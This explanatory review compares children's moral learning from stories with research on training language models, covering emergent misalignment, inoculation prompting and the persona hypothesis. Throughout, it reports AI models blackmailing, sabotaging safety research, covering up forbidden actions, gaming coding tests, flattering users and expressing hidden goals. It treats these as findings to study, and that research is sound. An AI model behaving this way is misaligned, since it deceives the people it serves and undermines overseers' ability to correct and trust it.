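### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect AI to behave badly. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports a blunter public version, quoting Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

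There is reasonable evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining. When the researchers ran a smaller version of their post-training, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests post-training was failing to remove the behaviour rather than causing it. Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea of personas, because post-training had taught the model more about how Claude behaves than about how other AI systems do.

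None of this evidence shows that science fiction in particular causes the bad behavior. Training on stories of good behavior could correct a bad habit whatever its source, so its success is weak evidence about where the habit came from. Pretraining text also contains many examples of people using secrets to save their jobs or their lives, and a model could have learned blackmail from them. Nobody has trained two versions of Claude, one with science fiction and one without. The closest experiment is Tice and colleagues', but their filter removed research papers and company news as well as novels.

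Kutasov and colleagues also propose that Claude treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it. In the original study, however, a model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. We would expect the opposite if it were only playing along with an obvious fiction. But characters in thrillers also believe that their situation is real, so the result doesn't settle whether the proposal is correct.

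Anthropic is testing its own product with its own tests, and has a commercial interest in showing that Claude has improved. It reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 this partly reflects training on very similar situations, and later models' training data may have included coverage of the test, which was widely publicised. The researchers acknowledge many of these problems, and note that their tests cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour and that other companies might not get the same results.

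### Documents about kindness to animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether a model learns compassion for animals, a value that developers mostly ignore, better from documents or from example conversations. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and measured compassion with 26 questions on subjects such as farming and city planning. Another language model graded each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considered the animals' interests and was open about trade-offs. This test is closer to moral reasoning than the choice between two actions, because a model that refuses to discuss the subject gets a low score.

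The model trained on documents scored 77 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the one trained on questions and compassionate answers. But the first model learned from about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the second from only 0.19 million, so the format may explain little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, and it may have favoured answers that resembled its own writing. In a separate comparison, documents by Gemini led to higher scores than documents by two other models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh attribute this to the quality of Gemini's documents, but a biased grader would produce the same result.

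Their most useful result for the persona hypothesis comes from an experiment with two sets of documents. Both presented concern for animals as sensible and beneficial, but only one added that AI assistants naturally develop such concern. The model trained on that set scored noticeably higher. The hypothesis predicts this, because those documents present compassion as part of the model's own role. Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for people, a subject the documents never mentioned, than models trained on similar documents about housing density.

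The documents described attention to animal welfare as something that respected institutions do and that leads to better results. They contained no moral arguments and no statements that the model ought to care. If the scores are reliable, a model can learn to give morally considerate answers without training on moral reasons, though it might do even better with them.

The advantage disappeared with unrelated training in following instructions. After 2,500 examples of this training, the model trained on documents scored 48 per cent and the other 42 per cent. After 5,000, both scored about 52 per cent. Tice and colleagues' models kept their good behaviour through far more further training. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues added their documents before post-training, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave theirs to a model already trained as an assistant. The amount of text may matter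 too, because even Tice and colleagues' late documents came to about 500 million tokens.

### Narrow lessons

Kutasov and colleagues reported that training on good reasons and good stories generalises well. Seven months later, their Anthropic colleague Jack Lindsey was less optimistic about alignment training as a whole. On behalf of the team that studies what happens inside Claude, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

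The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalise better than others, but even the best may not generalise far enough. Three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and false accusations reveal little about how a model will behave when it has a hacking task and an easy way to cheat. Lindsey's team hopes to find out by examining a model's internal activity, which could show whether reading thousands of stories about honest AI has made the model more honest or only taught it how such stories go.

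## Training language models on examples of wrongdoing, with and without a stated reason

A developer can also train a model on conversations in which the assistant does something wrong. In this kind of fine-tuning, developers usually train the model to predict only the assistant's words, so the wrongdoer is the role the model will later play with users, rather than a separate character such as a villain in a novel. Because the learner commits the act, such training is closer to practising wrongdoing than to watching it, and the examples aren't strictly depicted wrongdoing.

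Most of these experiments measured behaviour, usually as the share of harmful answers a model gave to questions unrelated to its training. None measured the quality of the models' moral reasoning.

### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because broad misbehaviour emerged from one narrow kind of example.

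Other kinds of bad examples have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, careers, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause this.

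Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, without giving it bad answers to imitate. They rewarded it for wrong answers it wrote itself, and it too became broadly misaligned. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to learning by practice.

### How large is the effect?

In the best-known result, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this figure comes from eight questions Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

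*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) used the same eight questions to test four models, so its results probably also overstate the typical effect. The table shows average scores from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
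| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code made every model much worse, but training on secure code also lowered the scores of Alibaba's two Qwen models. Secure code lowered Qwen3's score about a third as much as insecure code did, so some of the loss comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, training each one twice. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once.

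However, smaller models can also become misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters on wrong advice, and all of them did. Perhaps a small model can't tell that the code is insecure, whereas bad advice is easier to recognise.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In the seven training runs with a detectable effect, stopping at the last safe point preserved an average of 93 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. "Safe" means only that the model did not differ significantly from the copy trained on secure code, so the test could have missed a small effect.

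### Learning to play a villain

To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful training. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, became much more active. Costa and Vicente say it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Wang and colleagues found that steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it misbehave, and steering the misaligned versions away from it made them misbehave less.

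This suggests that depicted and practised wrongdoing might combine, with a model learning how villains talk from pretraining text and then learning from bad examples in its own role that it is playing one. That possibility doesn't establish that developers should filter villains out of pretraining text. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, which did not protect their model against fine-tuning on bad advice. But their filter left human villains in place, so a model that has never encountered a villain remains untested.

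Costa and Vicente propose that the training also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code. Since secure code alone produced more than half of the total increase, much of this damage isn't specific to wrongdoing.

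### The same code for a legitimate purpose

Betley and colleagues also trained models on a second dataset with the same insecure answers, but in this one the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned.

Because the code is identical in the two datasets, the flaws alone can't explain the broad change. The datasets differ in what the answer implies about the assistant. A programmer who hides a flaw in a stranger's code is probably malicious or at least careless, whereas one who gives a teacher a flawed example is being helpful. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching dataset does no broad harm because the request explains the assistant's behaviour without implying bad intentions.

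The control doesn't fully isolate intention, because asking for insecure code also makes insecure code the expected answer. The model may have changed less because it had less to learn.

Stating a reason also protects less than it first appeared to. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they worded the questions to resemble the classroom requests in the training data, 7.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with the same wording, so the insecure examples were responsible.

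### Which examples do the damage?

Paulo and colleagues asked whether some bad examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They then estimated how much each example had contributed, using a method called influence functions:

influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓ

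Here φ measures how harmful the model's answers are, and ℓ is the model's prediction loss on one training example. The symbol ∇ shows how each changes with the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. An example has high influence if adjusting the parameters to predict it better also makes the model's answers more harmful. Calculating H exactly would take too much computation, so the researchers approximated it.

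To check the estimates, they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, repeating each test 12 times with different random settings. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40 per cent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55 per cent. A model trained only on the least influential examples also became misaligned, so those examples were still harmful.

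A small number of bad examples can be enough to misalign a model. Training on 5 per cent of the advice produced misalignment rates of about 20 to 60 per cent, depending on which examples the researchers chose.

The worst examples are hard to identify by reading them. When Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of examples that an automatic safety classifier rated most harmful, the misalignment rate hardly changed. The most influential examples also varied from model to model. Some of the differences in misalignment may simply reflect how well the model learned what it was trained to do, since training on only the least influential fifth also made it give wrong career advice less often.

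Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Models trained on absurd advice more often gave absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent instead of misaligned, and this may explain the difference.

### Predicting the effect from the data

Influence functions require a model that already misbehaves. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to predict the harm before training. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to test for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each combination, a forecaster estimated how likely the failure was to become clearly more common.

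They scored forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the failure appeared received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The best language model they asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653. Models asked to predict how training would affect them did worse than chance.

A more structured method scored 0.801. One language model searches the dataset for harmful patterns, and another rates how strongly the data push towards the failure in question and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the target model showed it before training. The formula relied mostly on the breadth rating, which fits the idea that bad examples teach a general character.

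The researchers tested this method on stronger models and different datasets from those they used to develop it, which makes the result more convincing. But the method was right only about 70 per cent of the time on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent. Removing the examples it flagged from a real dataset of conversations usually improved the models' multiple-choice answers but did not clearly improve their behaviour in open-ended conversations.

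### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

Developers can't always find or remove every bad example in the training data. Inoculation prompting leaves the examples in and adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Developers fine-tune the model on this data, then remove the instruction before anyone uses the model. Unlike McGuire's attitude inoculation, inoculation prompting doesn't refute anything. Two teams developed the method independently and published it in October 2025.

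Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the method with a harmless example. They took simple maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns to use both Spanish and capitals. A developer who wants only the capitals can add an instruction to speak Spanish to every training question. Without that instruction, the trained model answers new questions in English but often still uses capitals. If the training instruction asks for capitals instead, the model learns to answer in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

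The proposed mechanism relies on the fact that training changes a model's parameters more when the model gave the text a low probability. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish words more probable, so training on them changes the model little. Capitals are still improbable, so the model learns to use them as a general habit.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. During later training, telling the model that it was Bob worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish. A similar association between a character called Alice and capital letters worked less well. In a related experiment with German, the name Alice protected the model only if it had first learned that Alice speaks German. The instruction therefore seems to work through what it leads the model to expect.

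Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. A single instruction describing the assistant as malicious almost eliminated broad misbehaviour in models trained on insecure code, although they still wrote insecure code. It also worked on models trained to cheat on tasks or to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder music.

Surprisingly, training a model on odd tastes causes some misalignment, even though there is nothing wicked about them. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats such answers as a sign of malice. The answers may instead suggest a character unlike the usual helpful assistant, whether or not that character is malicious.

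*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn something useful from flawed examples. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on programming solutions that cheated by producing the one answer a visible test checked for, and told it during training to write code that passed only that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It had probably learned programming syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheats without learning to cheat by default.

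Inoculation also reduced sycophancy in maths conversations, insulting replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Irrelevant instructions worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and use isn't enough to get the same benefit.

### A simple model of inoculation

Wichers and colleagues describe the mechanism with a short formal model. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait in context C. M₀ is the model before training, C₀ is an ordinary prompt, and Cₛ is a prompt that includes the instruction s. They assume that training continues until the model shows the trait, in the context it is trained in, at the level T* that the training data reward. If the instruction is present during training, the trait therefore changes by T* − T(M₀, Cₛ) in that context. A fraction k of this change carries over to ordinary prompts:

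change in the trait under ordinary prompts = k × (T* − T(M₀, Cₛ))

Suppose the training answers flatter the user 80 per cent of the time, the untrained model does so 10 per cent of the time, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises flattery from 10 to 80 per cent. If an instruction makes the untrained model flatter users 70 per cent of the time, training with that instruction adds only 10 points, and the finished model flatters users 20 per cent of the time without it. If the untrained model mostly ignores the instruction and flatters users only 20 per cent of the time, training adds 60 points, and the finished model flatters users 70 per cent of the time without it.

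The formula implies that developers should choose the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the bad behaviour. In four experiments, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it protected against learning it was between 0.57 and 0.90. The formula also predicts a side effect that the researchers observed. They wanted to teach a model empathy but not playfulness, and an instruction to be playful prevented it from learning either. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction had already produced some of the empathy that training was supposed to add.

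The formula is a worse fit for the model that learned to program from cheating examples. None of the instructions had made it cheat before training, so the formula predicts that the relevant ones would protect it no better than the irrelevant ones, but they protected it much better. The formula could fit this result if k were smaller for the relevant instructions, but Wichers and colleagues treat k as roughly constant, and found it close to 1 when they measured it in another model.

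### The trait is still there

An inoculated model has still learned the trait, much as the children in Bandura's experiment learned an attack they did not perform. Tan and colleagues found that related instructions could easily bring back broad misbehaviour, and that even an instruction about writing secure code did so to some extent.

Dubiński and colleagues studied this problem, which they call conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they tried to stop GPT-4.1 from identifying as Adolf Hitler after training on harmless facts that matched his biography. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name as its own 31 per cent of the time. Inoculation prevented this almost completely in most training runs. But when the researchers restored the training instruction, the inoculated models identified as Hitler nearly every time. Instructions that resembled it, or told the model to do the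 opposite, sometimes had the same effect. With a second inoculating instruction, far fewer prompts triggered the persona, so the outcome depends heavily on the wording.

*Conditional misalignment* also shows that mixing bad examples with good ones can hide the resulting misalignment. After GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, it gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions but gave some when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. Training on good conversations after the bad examples worked better. After 10,000 such conversations, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41 per cent of the time, even when the prompt resembled its earlier training.

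*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an instruction brings a trait back more strongly when its activations are closer to those of the training instruction. This helps explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can trigger the trait, since it often mentions the same things. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that using an invented word as the instruction did not prevent all accidental matches, as related prompts without the word still increased misalignment.

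These leftover triggers may matter less in commercial training. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where its models learn from their own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, restoring the instruction led it to give misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's wrong answers. Milder versions of the instruction no longer had any effect. However, a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B showed no comparable benefit.

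To use inoculation, a developer has to know in advance which behaviour to prevent, and small changes in wording can make the instruction much less effective. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

### Inoculating without an instruction

An instruction protects poorly if the model refuses to follow it or can't do what it asks. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model. They first train one adapter on separate examples that show only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the real training data. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The developer then discards the first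 adapter and keeps the second.

In one test, the researchers tried to teach a model to answer in French by training it on French answers written in a cipher, without it learning the cipher, which it could not produce on request. An inoculating instruction failed to stop it learning the cipher, but the adapters largely succeeded, even though the model never saw a plain French word during this training. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model on which ordinary inoculation had been ineffective because it refused to produce hate speech when instructed.

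The simplest version of the method left fewer and weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also kept less of the behaviour the researchers wanted the model to learn. Two variants kept more of that behaviour but suppressed the unwanted trait less and left more triggers. Across nine experiments, the adapters had a better average trade-off than the other methods, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better.

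## Which human findings carry over to language models

Some results from language models closely resemble results from children. Children confess more readily after a story about an honest hero, but not after one about a punished liar. Similarly, documents about well-behaved AI changed a model's choices far more than documents about badly behaved AI. An inoculated model keeps a bad trait without showing it, much as the children in Bandura's experiment remembered an attack without copying it. People and models may learn from such material in similar ways, or the resemblance may be superficial.

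The human and model studies also measure different outcomes. Most of the human findings are about behaviour or moral judgement, while most of the model results are about compliance with harmful requests or a choice between two actions.

### What would count as carrying over

A human finding carries over if researchers have measured the same pattern in models, or if the process that produces that pattern in people has an identifiable counterpart in training. A matching process is more useful to a developer because it helps predict what will happen in untested situations, where a matching pattern alone is a poor guide.

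Research on word learning shows that similar results can come from different processes. In *Baby Scale* (2026), researchers trained models on transcripts of videos from individual children aged 6 to 36 months. The probabilities the models gave to words correlated with children's learning of those words. But according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), children learn more from the same amount of new language as they go on, while models do not.

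*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that a match between a model's learning curve and a child's is only a correlation. Better evidence would come from changing the training data, their order or the model's design, and checking whether learning changes as the theory predicts. Experiments on harmful training data make such changes, but few were designed to test a theory about children.

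### The case for treating training as an upbringing

Maini and colleagues modelled their training data on child development. They describe adults as first keeping children in safe surroundings, then introducing subjects such as violence and injustice in lessons that explain them, and also teaching children to avoid bad influences. Filtered text, rewritten text and refusals correspond to these steps. Kutasov and colleagues instead wrote stories about AI characters with good mental health, because a model's knowledge of characters comes largely from human psychology and they hoped the model would generalise as a healthy person might.

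Neither team tested the comparison, but *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why it might hold. To predict text, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds think and talk. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. When the model trains on an answer, it also learns what sort of character would give that answer. This would explain why training on code with hidden flaws makes a model behave worse in general, while training on the same flaws does much less harm if the user asked for them. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to bully if adults praise her for bullying, but learns to act if they praise her for playing a bully in a school play.

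Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the same argument, reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the developers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, Claude no longer expressed that desire.

There is good evidence that the Assistant borrows from characters in the training text. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example from writing about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that answer.

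But a model can only learn human patterns that people have written down, and what people write about themselves is often wrong. In many stories, forbidding something makes it irresistible, whereas ordinary age labels made no difference to how appealing Dutch pupils found a film or game. A model that learned about people from stories might therefore write a character who is more tempted by prohibitions than real children are.

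Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude completed the user's sentence with the coin result for the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and the result for the poisoning plan 1 per cent of the time. The pretrained model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote even when it wasn't writing the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues add that longer post-training may make future models less like human characters.

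### The case against

A presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science compares aligning AI with raising a teenager or mentoring a difficult student, but it also describes care as something humans evolved. The best-known objection to such comparisons builds on that point. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in 2008 in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, which describes a starship captain who takes a control lever from an alien ship and expects it to work in his own. Yudkowsky argues that kind but strict parenting is like that lever, because it works on children only through the complicated machinery evolution gave them for responding to kindness and discipline. He expected a loving home to have no such effect on an AI without that machinery.

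The objection is weaker against language models than against the programs Yudkowsky had in mind. He assumed that an AI would have a humanlike reaction only if programmers deliberately wrote it in. But GPT-4o started praising Nazis after it was trained on insecure code, and nobody had programmed it to do so, which shows that models can acquire complicated reactions to training that nobody designed. He was still right that a method's success with children is no evidence that it will work on an AI until someone has found what in the AI would respond to it.

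Training differs from childhood in several ways that matter here. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) points out that models get feedback on every unit of text they predict, whereas children learn language through both prediction and interaction. A model trained on "Pinocchio" therefore learns to predict the character's lies, while a child only hears them.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) notes that models need far more data than children to learn language, and *Baby Scale* puts the gap at many orders of magnitude. One reading of the Washington story made some children more honest a few minutes later, while Tice and colleagues used thousands of documents for each test question, so the two studies tested very different kinds of exposure.

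Models also don't have a developmental timetable like a child's. Timing can matter in training, but no single order has worked best. Maini and colleagues think that risks a model absorbs early are the hardest to remove, but Sam and colleagues found that the best time to introduce safety material depended on how they ran the finished model. In one comparison by Tice and colleagues, documents about AI behaving well worked almost as well when they appeared only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training as when they were spread throughout. The misalignment rates after post-training were 15.2 and 13.2 per cent respectively.

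The comparison with parents can also mislead people about responsibility. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, treats the engineers who train a model as its early parents and its users as the community it moves through. The review objects that developers can use the metaphor to blame a model's surroundings, as an absent parent might blame a child's. Developers come close to designing a model and choosing every word it is exposed to, which parents don't do with their children.

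### The findings compared

In the table, "pattern" means that researchers have measured a similar result in models, whatever the cause. "Doubtful" means that the evidence is indirect or has another likely explanation.

| Human finding | Process in people | Possible counterpart in training | Evidence from models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about honest heroes help; stories about punished liars don't clearly help | Children copy someone who acts well and wins approval | Documents change what the model expects an AI to do | Good-AI documents lowered misaligned choices far more than filtering did | Pattern yes, process unclear |
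| Explaining works better than being told | Children look for the reasons behind events | The model learns to predict reasons as well as actions | Examples with ethical reasoning worked better than examples without it | Pattern partly, process doubtful |
| Untested beliefs are easy to attack | People have no practice in answering objections | The model has few examples of harm to learn from | Filtering weakened recognition of toxic text | Partly |
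| Children learn acts they don't perform | They expect a scolding | The behaviour becomes tied to certain prompts | Inoculated traits return with the training instruction | Pattern yes, process different |
| Children give simpler moral reasons after a violent scene | The scene brings simple ideas to mind | Earlier text changes what the model predicts next | Grim stories lowered scores on a test of moral judgement | Doubtful |
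| Violence excites viewers, or numbs them over time | Bodily arousal; fading emotion | None known | Toxic text slightly improved internal detection of toxicity | No |
| Guilt about a virtual wrong goes with greater concern about harm | An unpleasant feeling about one's own act | Models can write guilty characters | None | No evidence |
| Conspicuous warnings attract people | Resentment at losing a freedom | Models can write rebellious characters | None | No evidence |
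| Children may confess to please adults | A wish for approval | Training that rewards preferred answers | Some models flatter users | Doubtful |
| Moral reasoning matures in stages | Growing up and meeting harder problems | None known | Stage scores change with a setting | No |
| Discussion with peers improves reasoning | People respond to each other's reasons | Training on criticised and rewritten answers | Rewritten answers worked better, but without peers | Doubtful |

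### Good examples and good reasons

Stories about honest heroes are only a loose match for documents about good AIs. Washington's father praises him, and the praise may be part of why the story works. Nobody has tested whether approval matters in documents about AI. Tice and colleagues' documents about bad AIs are also a poor match for "Pinocchio", because they were designed to show an AI choosing the wrong action, not suffering for it. The experiments on models therefore can't show whether punishing the wrongdoer helps.

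One detail does match well, since both children and models may need a link between an example and their own role. Younger children seemed to need to be told to be like George Washington, and documents about kindness to animals affected a model more when they linked that kindness to AI assistants.

The findings on explanation are similar for children and language models, but the processes behind them may differ. In Walker and Lombrozo's experiments, the children who had to come up with explanations themselves did best, and those whom the experimenter told the moral did less well. A model that trains on finished explanations is more like the children who were told the moral.

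Some further evidence suggests that reasons help models with moral judgement. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model, Mistral-7B, was better at predicting moral verdicts and writing moral rules of thumb when its training also included the name of the moral foundation at stake, a broad concern such as care or fairness. This doesn't show that the model reasoned better, because the name may just be a useful clue to the verdict.

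### Sheltering and hidden learning

The evidence that sheltering weakens the ability to recognize harm is better for models than for people. Models trained on filtered text were worse at identifying toxic text than models trained on unfiltered text, whereas McGuire never compared sheltered beliefs with beliefs that people often hear challenged. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that training on harmful text has sometimes made models safer and sometimes less safe.

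McGuire thought people with untested beliefs lacked both the motivation and the practice to defend them. Nothing suggests that a model trained on filtered data lacks motivation. It has probably just seen too few examples to tell harmful text from harmless text, so this finding carries over only in part.

Learning without performing carries over more clearly, and Kutasov and colleagues found an example besides inoculation. After training on documents about Claude's constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and a gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned how Claude is supposed to think but didn't always answer that way themselves.

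The reasons a learned behavior doesn't appear seem to differ between children and language models, though. Bandura's children presumably feared a scolding, but that kind of fear can't explain why telling an inoculated model to do the opposite of a trait sometimes brings the trait back.

### Feelings, prohibitions and approval

Explanations based on bodily arousal, such as a raised heart rate, do not carry over to language models because models have no bodies. The evidence suggests that numbness does not carry over either. A person who has grown numb to cruelty should notice it less, but adding 4chan posts to a model's training text slightly improved its internal detection of toxic language.

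Priming more plausibly carries over, because a model's prompt affects what it writes next. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models grim stories before a standard test of moral judgement. After 100 first-person accounts of violent crime, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60 to 49 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 53 to 39 per cent. GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 came to accept mild wrongs they had previously rejected, which Yu and colleagues call moral desensitisation.

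But other models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3, became stricter and condemned harmless behaviour, which desensitisation wouldn't predict. Yu and colleagues compared the stories with no story, so some of the drop may come from putting any long, irrelevant text before a question. The content probably matters too, since first-person stories did more damage than third-person versions with the same meaning. The stories didn't change the models' parameters, so their effect is more like the short-lived effect of a violent clip on the reasons children give than the effect of years of violent television.

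Models can write about guilt and resentment. Claude expresses distress after repeated harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues know of nothing in its post-training that would directly encourage this. They also warn that a model trained to deny having emotions, or to deny that it deserves moral consideration, might learn to play a character who is lying and resentful. That would somewhat resemble human resistance to control, but it is only a prediction. No experiment has tested whether training a model on stories about remorseful wrongdoers improves its behavior, or whether forbidding a subject makes a model more likely to raise it.

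Post-training seems to resemble the wish for approval in that it rewards the answers people prefer, and it can produce models that flatter their users. But it works differently, because a child already wants approval when the story begins and learns from the story how to get it. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the father's praise for George like any other text, and rewards come only later, if at all.

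### Stages and discussion partners

Kasat and colleagues placed most models' answers in Kohlberg's two highest stages, but a high score isn't evidence that a model has matured. A 2025 EMNLP paper reports that turning on Qwen3-235B's reasoning mode raised its moral-stage score from 2.68 to 2.81. Many models also scored higher in Chinese than in English. Maturation can't explain these differences, because they appear when a user changes a setting or the language.

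A fairer test would use copies of a model saved at intervals during training. If reasons about punishment appeared first and reasons about law and rights later, models would at least share the order Kohlberg found. Even then, a simpler explanation would be that talk of punishment is more common in the training text or easier to predict.

The closest language-model result to peer discussion is Kutasov and colleagues' finding that advice worked much better as training data after Claude had rewritten it. But Claude was revising its own work, and the model trained only on the final answer. Berkowitz and Gibbs's students, by contrast, had partners who could object to their reasons. Researchers could test whether such exchanges matter by training one model on whole arguments between two characters and another on only the conclusions.

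### Pinocchio and Washington as a training experiment

The Washington and Pinocchio stories differ in several ways. A training experiment could separately vary what the character does, what happens afterwards, and whether a narrator explains why honesty matters.

Suppose a clinic tells an AI assistant not to edit its patient records. The assistant edits one anyway and damages it, and the manager asks what happened. The story then continues in one of four ways: the assistant confesses and the manager praises it (the Washington version), confesses and loses its access, lies and loses its access when the manager finds out (the Pinocchio version), or lies and gets away with it. In half of the stories in each group, a narrator also explains why the truth matters, for instance because a doctor might rely on the damaged record. The other half have a neutral passage of the same length. This gives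 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sets of stories. In a ninth set, which serves as the control, the stories end before the manager asks what happened.

A tenth set would repeat the explained Washington version with a human clerk instead of an AI. Each set should cover the same thousands of plots, with identical wording up to the point where the versions diverge. Kutasov and colleagues got a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories. Matching that would take about 14,000 stories of 1,000 tokens per set. In *TF1-EN-3M*, Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2025) generated three million fables with small open models, at about $0.135 per thousand with their preferred model. At that price, all 140,000 stories would cost about $19, though longer stories would cost somewhat more.

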